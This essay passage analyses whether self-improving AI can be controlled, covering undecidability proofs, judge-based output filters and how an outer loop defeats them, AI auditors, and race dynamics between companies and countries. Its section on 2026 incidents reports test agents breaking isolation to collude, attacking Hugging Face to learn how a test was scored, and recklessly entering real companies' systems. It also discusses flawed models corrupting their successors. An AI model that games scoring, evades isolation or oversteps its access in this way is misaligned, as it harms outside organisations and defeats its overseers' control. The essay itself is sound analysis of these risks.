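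In its reply, CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people choose what to compute for reasons, and that makes them partly predictable. Engineers could design a machine that runs only certain kinds of program. CSER claims only that no theorem rules out predicting such a machine's effects, not that predicting them would be easy.

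*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a design might work. The designer starts with a few components proven to have a certain property and combines them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. For example, an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, and so does any finite stack of such networks.

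People could in principle check a system that always stops by trying every input, but there are far too many inputs to try. A 300-bit input, about 40 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running a judge on each answer and replacing any answer it rejects with a harmless stock one. This takes extra computing time and reduces accuracy somewhat.

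However, the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. Someone has to write down what counts as an acceptable answer in every situation. Melo and colleagues leave that problem to others, though it is most of what worries people about alignment.

The guarantee can also disappear when someone reuses the model. If a language model has to stop after a fixed number of words, a judge can inspect each answer. But a programmer can put the model inside a loop that acts on its answers and feeds the results back in. The judge has approved the individual answers but not their combined effect, and the whole system may never stop. Melo and colleagues would cap the total number of steps, which restores the guarantee of stopping but limits how long a task the agent can take on. This is a serious drawback for AI research, where much of an agent's value comes from working for days without help.

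### Yampolskiy's case

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader argument that does not rest on one theorem. He points out that computer scientists normally ask whether a problem is solvable before they try to solve it. As far as he could find, nobody had shown that AI can be controlled, even in principle. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, but he concentrates on the worst case, a recursively self-improving superintelligence, because he expects that people will eventually have to face it.

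He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never completely safe AI, and that this is not enough when a failure could end humanity. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of a later book, therefore argues that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it.

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's objection that saying something cannot be done is an enormously strong statement. It covers every method anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes mathematical impossibility from the everyday kind, which only means "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants to establish mathematical impossibility, but the proofs that come closest, such as the one about harm checkers, concern arbitrary programs rather than the ones careful engineers would choose to build.

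In an interview, Yampolskiy also compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into premises. Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has achieved with any complex software. Proofs about a self-modifying system can approach certainty but not reach it, because the system could keep parts of its code elsewhere. An existential failure, unlike an ordinary security breach, leaves no second chance.

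The analogy is weaker than it looks, because perpetual motion would break a law of physics and no comparable law forbids control. Lasting safety also doesn't require zero risk. If the chance of losing control is 1 percent every year, the chance of losing it within a century is about 63 percent, which is Yampolskiy's point. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, the chance of ever losing control is below 10 percent. So the important question is whether people would reduce the risk faster than new capabilities raise it.

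Yampolskiy's point about second chances is his most convincing. Engineers usually make things safer by studying failures, and they can do that only if they survive them. He goes too far when he says there is no such thing as partial safety from existential harm, because a 1 percent chance of extinction is far better than a 50 percent chance. But his argument is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence of control before building a superintelligence than before releasing an ordinary product.

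### The incidents of 2026

Several AI companies had failures of this survivable kind in 2026, when models under test entered other organisations' computer systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

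Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

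In Anthropic's cases, people had left network access open, and the models used it because they were pursuing the task they had been given. None of the incidents required a machine as brilliant as the prisoner Vinge imagined. Nor did they depend on undecidability, since no theorem prevents engineers from configuring a network correctly. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether control is possible in principle. They do show that several leading companies did not reliably confine the models they had in 2026, which is more worrying in practice.

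These cases may exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, because cybersecurity tests ask models to attack things. But the public knows only about the cases that someone noticed, and a more capable model could do more damage after the same human mistake.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution about drawing a trend from such incidents. They point out that a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people can monitor and interrupt does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare, and that a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. The incidents suggest that safeguards had no margin left in some tests.

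### How a flaw passes to the next generation

In an intelligence explosion, people would have to control a series of machines, each of which helps to build the next. A flaw can pass down the series unintentionally. Suppose a model tends to overrate confident answers. If the company uses it to grade its successor's answers during training, the successor learns to sound more confident, and may then favor confidence even more when it grades the next model. Flaws can also pass through training data that the older model wrote, or get past a test that it designed badly.

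In a made-up example, each new generation of models has a 2 percent chance of acquiring a serious flaw. If flaws are never removed, the chance that the current model is flawed is about 33 percent after 20 generations. If tests find and remove any existing flaw half the time in each generation, that chance settles at about 2 percent, however many generations follow. So a long chain of models can stay fairly safe without perfect copying, provided that the tests are independent of the models. If a flawed model helps to run the tests, the tests may miss its flaw. In the extreme case, which worries Ord, an unaligned AI deliberately corrupts its successors.

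*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves a general limit on such tests. It treats self-modification as a rule that turns one program into another. Whether a safe program will still be safe after the next change is a property of how the program behaves, so Rice's theorem applies again, and no procedure can answer the question for every program. A system can keep its safety certificate automatically only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

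Gumbau Mezquita presents this partly as an answer to Melo and colleagues. If a machine is made to always stop, people can check that machine, but not whatever it turns into. Like the earlier theorem, though, this one concerns a procedure that must work for every case. He accepts that people may be able to certify one fixed system at one moment. They could therefore check each new generation and refuse to run any that failed, but every inspection would make that generation take longer.

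Companies might save time by having an AI system do the checking. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI, which would need its own auditor, and so on without end. This argument doesn't always hold, because checking is sometimes far easier than creating. A simple program can verify a mathematical proof that only a much more capable system could have found. But nobody knows how to state "this model will not harm people" as a mathematical theorem, so for now this kind of checking helps with only part of the problem.

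A machine that cares about its own goals would face the same difficulty. Yampolskiy cites the economist Joshua Gans's point that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI may be unable to control it. This gives the machine a reason not to switch one on, and is one way Chalmers's unwilling machines might come about. Counting on this would be unwise, since a reckless machine might not consider the risk.

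### Designs that change the loop

People could avoid having to control an autonomous general agent by building a different kind of system. Several proposals leave out some part of what such an agent would contribute to AI research, so each gives up some capability.

#### Tools and bounded services

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He proposes building "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine all three. A program that designs chips better than any engineer but does nothing else would qualify.

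Drexler came to a similar view. In a 2015 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), he contrasted two paths. On the dangerous one, open-ended self-improvement produces a single system with broad knowledge of the world and its own long-range goals. On the other, developers improve AI in measured, repeatable steps to produce superb learners that start out knowing very little. People then teach each system a speciality and give it problems to solve. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler argued that early thinkers pictured superintelligence as something like a human mind because they had so little real AI to look at.

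These designs remove the agent that runs the whole research cycle, which was the most direct way for one machine's goals to shape the next machine. They still allow recursive improvement, which is part of Drexler's safer path. A collection of narrow tools might automate most of AI research, so research could still speed up greatly even if people had to join the pieces together. The main loss is the ability to hand over an entire project, which is a lot of what companies now pay for.

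Luuk gives a reason to think the trade is worthwhile. He argues that intelligence affects the world only through what a system knows and can do, so restricting knowledge and permissions limits the damage even from a very intelligent system. But Melo and colleagues showed that turning a tool into an agent can take little more than an outer loop, so someone has to keep the restriction in place.

#### Systems that predict but do not act

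A system could also answer questions and leave all action to people. For example, it might predict which of fifty proposed experiments would improve a model most, and researchers would decide whether to run it. This puts a person between each answer and its effects, but it slows the work and rules out tasks that need thousands of quick decisions, such as managing a large training run.

A system that only answers questions can still do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues note that it might manipulate the people who use it. It can also do harm without any bad intent. Suppose people trust the system completely and ask whether a bank will fail. If it answers yes, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it answers no, they stay and the bank survives. Either answer would be accurate, so training for accuracy does not determine which one the system gives. The more people rely on such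 a system, the more its predictions affect what happens.

#### Amplified people

Vinge preferred intelligence amplification, which he thought would be much easier than building a mind from nothing because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. In 1993 he reckoned that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to encourage research on how the two could work together.

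Amplifying human intelligence keeps people as the designers in the loop of self-improvement, so no step depends on a machine whose goals nobody shares. But people improve slowly, because nobody can copy a skilled researcher a thousand times overnight, and deeper changes to the brain would take years to test.

For some years, a strong chess player with a computer could beat the computer alone. Programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little and may get in the way. If research goes the same way, amplification would work early in an explosion, but people would later be approving suggestions they could not improve.

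Vinge had doubts because of humanity's violent past, and he also warned that amplifying individuals' intelligence could create "a rather sinister elite". A person with vastly greater powers might be no easier to control than a machine.

#### A person at every step

The most direct way to interrupt the loop is to let AI systems propose changes to their successors but not adopt any without a person's approval. This gives people a regular chance to find inherited flaws. It also slows development, and reviewers will reject some good designs because they do not understand them.

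In Luuk's simulations, approval steps had the greatest effect where work was otherwise fast. In digital work, they cut a superintelligent agent's lead over one that guessed almost at random from 77-fold to 18-fold. In physical work, where slow experiments already limited both agents, the lead fell only from 82-fold to 43-fold. But approval in this model only adds a delay, and no one reviews or rejects proposals.

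A reviewer's approval is useful only if the reviewer can tell a good design from a bad one. If each generation takes a month to develop, a two-week review adds about half to that time. If AI cuts development to a day, the same review takes up 14 of the 15 days, and the designs are probably much harder to understand by then. The company would have the strongest reason to shorten the review when its reviewers needed more time.

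## Why competitors who want to slow down may not

A company that rushes its safety reviews may know it is taking a risk but see no better option. If its rivals will build the same system anyway, it will lose the lead by slowing down and may not make anyone safer. Vinge's claim that a ban only lets someone else build the technology first depends on this reasoning, which holds only in some circumstances.

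### A game with two players

Suppose two companies, or two countries, each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and its slower rival gets 0. If both race, each gets only 1, because both spend heavily and neither gains a lead. If anyone loses control of an AI system, both get −10 instead. These numbers are illustrative.

The table shows a company's average payoff at three levels of danger.

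| | No danger | 10% chance of losing control if anyone races | 10% if one races, 20% if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, its rival slows | 4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| It slows, its rival races | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Both race | 1 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

If racing carries no danger, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival goes slowly, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both went slowly. Promising to slow down doesn't help in this case, because each company would gain by breaking its promise.

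If any racing brings a 10 percent chance of losing control, a company that races alone has a 90 percent chance of 4 and a 10 percent chance of −10, which averages 2.6. That is less than the 3 it gets if both slow down, so a company that trusts its rival to slow down will slow down too. But if it expects the rival to race, racing is still better, because it averages −0.1 while slowing down alone yields −1. With these numbers, a company should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 69 percent chance that its rival will.

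If two companies racing are twice as dangerous as one, each does best by slowing down whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty or has to trust the other.

Greater danger makes restraint easier if both sides recognise the danger. Trust starts to matter once the chance of losing control passes about 7 percent. Suppose the true figure is 10 percent but one company thinks it is 5 percent. That company will race whatever its rival does. The rival, which knows the true figure, will expect this and race as well.

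Fear of the rival can have the same effect. Suppose a government thinks that losing the race would be a disaster in itself, worth −5 instead of 0. Slowing down alone then averages −5.5, even in the most dangerous case in the table. Racing against a racing rival would be better than that even if it carried a 50 percent chance of losing control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might reason this way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems unacceptable. (Both sides would still prefer to slow down together. The fear only makes it more dangerous to trust the other side.)

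### When rivals can watch each other

Companies can change their speed over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can do so at any moment. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the top speed at which the firms can improve their AI. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's AI exceeds what safety research can handle.

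A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Racing is the only one of the two policies that can last if the danger, measured as a rate, is below

(1 − g)(α − β)

while universal racing stops being stable if the danger is above

(1 − g)α

Between these values, firms may settle into either racing or pacing, as in the middle column of the table. The factor 1 − g is the growth in capability that a firm gives up by keeping to the speed of safety research. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up and g rises to 0.9, firms give up less growth by pacing. The cutoffs then fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make firms hold back. This is a good reason to fund safety research, even for people who doubt that it will solve alignment.

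Fudenberg and Koh also find that if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and the existing systems would stay dangerous in the meantime. When the gap is in the middle range, pacing also requires each firm to find out fairly quickly if the other cheats. The longer a firm can hide a better model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and companies do use their best models internally before releasing them.

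### Racing to the precipice

Companies can also move faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

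A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's victory. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has only added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

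s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely, while a higher μ, meaning that skill matters more relative to cutting corners, makes it less likely. When μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams take full precautions, but with five teams the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If those five teams halve their enmity, the chance falls to 20 percent.

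Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. In one two-team case, with all other settings unchanged, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. There are exceptions. For example, if enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

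There is some evidence that people behave like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players chose unsafe development more often when they were falling behind. The game also had the three regions that Fudenberg and Koh found. For players who stick to one policy throughout, unsafe development was the only stable choice when the maximum risk was below about 52 percent, either choice was stable from there up to about 92 percent, and only safe development was stable above that. These percentages depend on the prizes in the game, so they don't indicate how much risk real companies would accept before choosing safe development.

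Armstrong's result about knowledge seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to one another, so a team can use information about its rivals only to decide how many precautions to skip. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to make restraint conditional, because each can start racing if it sees the other do so. Rules that make companies reveal their capabilities are therefore likely to work better alongside a common limit than without one.

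### How the least cautious can decide for everyone

In the precipice model, only the winner's precautions affect how safe the outcome is. If five teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, however careful the other four are.

The least cautious company may simply be the one that most underestimates the danger, rather than a reckless one. In the two-player game, a company races regardless of what the other does if it thinks the chance of losing control is below about 7 percent. Suppose the true chance is 10 percent, and each of five companies independently has a one in six chance of estimating it at below 7 percent. There is then a 60 percent chance that at least one company makes this mistake, even if most of them judge the danger correctly.

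One careful company may still reduce the risk by slowing down alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. When they race, they take 18 months. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but not as much, so the risk falls by much less than under the common rule.

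Gan gives two reasons why companies race. Each counts only its own share of the harm its speed might cause, and each wants the commercial prize for arriving early. He finds that the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 44 percent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75 percent.

These figures show how the incentives might fit together, but they are poor evidence of how strong the incentives are. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then set the strength of the contest for the prize so that the companies would race at that speed. The model therefore largely assumes what a sceptic would want proved, that competition makes the companies go so fast.

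Gan finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its research findings immediately. No company could get ahead, so none would have a reason to rush. He admits that, in practice, open releases come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read them.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It argued in its new policy that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors were "blazing ahead", as NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat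 From US Government* reported. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, Rodriguez (2026) notes.

Anthropic's argument fits the middle column of the table, where slowing down alone is a mistake. But Kaplan's version is too strong if Gan is even roughly right, since one company's restraint would then help somewhat. The argument is also convenient, because it lets a company carry on while agreeing that everyone should stop. A company could answer this objection by promising to stop if the others do. It would lose little if they refused, but it would need some way to check that they had stopped.

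Seven months later the industry's leaders said publicly that they wanted to slow down. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for the industry to do so: AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could go wrong. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment work. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

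In November, Anthropic introduced a new frontier model anyway, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, had predicted in September that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". His remark appeared in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a digest of comments in the Chinese press by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

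The releases do not prove that the executives were insincere. If a company expects its rivals to race, it will behave the same way whether it wants a joint slowdown or is only pretending to. Amodei had also said that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast. Anthropic committed to only one of his three steps by itself, giving outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. The other two, agreed limits within the industry and between countries, required coordination.

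Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, despite his support, thought research was unlikely to slow down, though companies might keep new capabilities from the public. A company that holds back a release loses revenue, but it can still use the model to help build the next one, so the feedback loop continues.

#### Restraint without permission

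David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down by themselves if their models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right if two racers are much more dangerous than one, as in the last column of the table. In that case, a company that believes its own warnings should slow down whatever its rivals do. If the danger is smaller, or is much the same however many companies race, a company can sincerely want to slow down and still need to know what the others will do. His remark is a useful challenge to executives who describe the danger as enormous, because by their own estimates they may be in the last column.

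Some companies have held back alone. Rodriguez says that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It later released the model, although the safety testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on November 30. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had argued against unilateral commitments. These cases are evidence that competition doesn't rule out all restraint, but the companies mostly lost weeks of training or delayed sales rather than giving up a place at the frontier.

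Pausing may also set a company back further as AI takes over more of the research. Rodriguez points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If its rival's AI could do all the research, the rival might make several months' worth of progress at the old rate in that month, and the gap would keep growing. A voluntary pause would then be hardest during an intelligence explosion, which is a strong argument for agreeing on limits earlier.

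Amodei acknowledges a conflict in Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top", but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy therefore encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. If Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, as thezvi believes, the safety improvements do not justify the faster race.

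### Washington and Beijing

Companies in one country have a way to slow down together that rival countries lack. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, Amodei pointed out that a single law can bind every Western company, so each can count on its rivals to comply. He saw no comparable way to bind the United States and China.

The American government did not want such a law in September. The day after Amodei's essay, Trump said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He later called the industry's warnings a hoax. His slogan implies that second place is worth very little, and in the game, that belief keeps both sides racing even at a high risk of losing control. The White House Accord, which six companies signed at the end of September,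 provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects it to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

China's reaction was also hostile. The foreign ministry objected within two days, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), and the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But Amodei had also called for tighter controls on the chips that China can buy. The ministry was responding to the chip controls, and the Global Times complained that he wanted to hold China back and exclude it from global AI governance. The same editorial, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. China's rejection of a proposal designed partly to keep it behind is weak evidence about how it would respond to equal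 limits on both countries.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would keep going and take the lead. Rodriguez reports in *China's AI runs on American chips* that Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Amodei accepts a version of this objection, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

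The objection usually assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. But ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese labs were 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

The figure for the current gap comes mainly from Epoch, a research organisation, which found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The larger figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP reasoned that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, which should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past. It estimated that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

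ChinaTalk suspects that the true benefit of following is a little larger, because Chinese labs can also buy training data and practice environments cheaply once American labs have moved on, copy proven methods, and learn from research gossip or theft. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, sheltered from the wind.

These numbers are rough. IFP had little evidence about how much distillation helps, and other estimates vary a good deal. Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead, since American labs often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months for this, which would make the present gap roughly nine months. The benefit of following also changes over time. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to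 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to hide the code it writes, and code is where Chinese labs seem to have copied most. (It is also what matters most for automating AI research.)

Even so, American companies could slow down for much longer before losing their lead if Chinese companies rely on copying them. Suppose, using invented speeds, that American companies halve their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs. A seven-month lead would last 14 months, giving American companies seven extra months for safety work. But if Chinese companies also slowed by a quarter because they had less to copy, the lead would last 28 months and the extra time would be 14 months. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, so whether the United States could get that much time without an agreement might depend on how much Chinese companies rely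 on copying.

How much of its lead a country loses also depends on how it slows down. By IFP's reasoning, each doubling of compute is worth about the same amount of time. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if American labs gave up half their compute, they would lose about a quarter of the 13 months, or a little over three months. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or on automated research to use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. It thinks delaying releases might leave the gap unchanged, because Chinese labs would have to wait for new models to learn from. But delayed releases do not slow the loop inside American companies, so they are much less useful against an intelligence explosion.

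A lab that catches up by copying other companies' models may not be able to overtake them. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of one of his reasons, which was that distillation could narrow the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass the models it copied. If other Chinese labs follow his example and succeed, China will depend less on American progress, and the estimate will become too optimistic about slowing down.

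However, limited access to chips makes it harder for Chinese companies to compete. China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute by renting computers abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, and new American rules restrict the renting. The largest Chinese companies have stockpiled chips, which will reduce the effect on them, but smaller labs such as DeepSeek are much more exposed.

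#### How large a lead is enough?

Companies have often argued that rules would let China get ahead, even when those rules would barely slow the companies down. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The argument is far weaker against requirements to test models and report the results than against a real slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes this point about the modest safety rules proposed in 2025, which it calls relatively cheap.

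For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that people keep finding new reasons to think China is about to catch up, such as its talent and electricity, even though these count for little without advanced chips. As for talent, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

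A country that will slow down only once its lead is comfortable, but never says how large a lead that would be, can put off slowing down forever. It may even speed up AI research to widen the lead, which uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide. Amodei did offer figures in the 2025 interview, suggesting that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe. The same share of a seven-month lead is less than two months.

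## Technologies that were held back, and why

Vinge claims that a ban merely lets someone else get there first. If this holds without exception, then whenever one group has turned down a useful technology, we should find that another took it up.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but left it alone because it might harm others. By late 2023 the group had investigated three, which *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists with rough estimates of what people gave up. Some countries turned away from nuclear power, losing 1 to 10 billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Drug companies and ethics boards avoided challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, this led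 to the loss of 1 to 10 trillion dollars and 100,000 to a million lives. Governments have also held back from geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which might be worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century.

These estimates involve a lot of guesswork, but even the low ends are large. So people do sometimes turn down enormous gains. However, none of the three technologies would have let one country dominate another, so weapons are a better test. AI Impacts lists weapons and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that it has not investigated.

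Five things help explain what happened when technologies were held back: how large an advantage the technology offered, how many groups could have built it, whether outsiders could see violations, whether there were substitutes, and whether the restraint lasted or only caused a delay.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and the laboratory dropped the experiment. Over the next two years, it became much easier to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they had discussed the risks. Grace (2015) found in *The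 Asilomar Conference* that everyone complied.

The halt lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made such rules a condition of its funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

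Laboratories gave up fairly little by stopping, because the halt delayed them and their rivals by the same few months. But commercial pressure grew quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the halt. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and they kept working with the results after they learned of the breach (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). The university investigated only because of rumours. An observer in one laboratory there said it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

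Genentech also found a legal way round the rules. Cloning natural human genes required a maximum-security laboratory, so the company had chemists build an artificial insulin gene, which the rules did not cover. It produced insulin this way in 1978, and the NIH began relaxing the rules late that year. The rules had done more to steer the technology towards a method without the feared hazard than to hold it back.

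The scientists never meant the halt to be permanent, and the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace is unsure whether the scientists could have stopped the field indefinitely if the dangers had been real. Many of them wanted to get on with their experiments, and many believed that nobody should constrain science.

Even this much self-restraint is unusual. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases somewhat similar to AI in which private groups coordinated to make a technology safer. Groups seem more likely to do this when the risk is vivid, the field is small, respected scientists and journals back the effort, and the government looks ready to step in. Nearly all of these conditions held at Asilomar. In another case, the physicist Leo Szilard tried in 1939 to persuade his colleagues to keep their work on nuclear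 fission secret. As Vinge would have predicted, a group in Paris published anyway.

### Editing and cloning people

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him, and he went to prison for three years. The law in 70 countries treats such editing as too dangerous, according to Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*. *Trust in Science* compares the campaign against embryo editing with Asilomar. In both cases, informal talks among scientists led to a published letter calling for a ban, and then to a conference.

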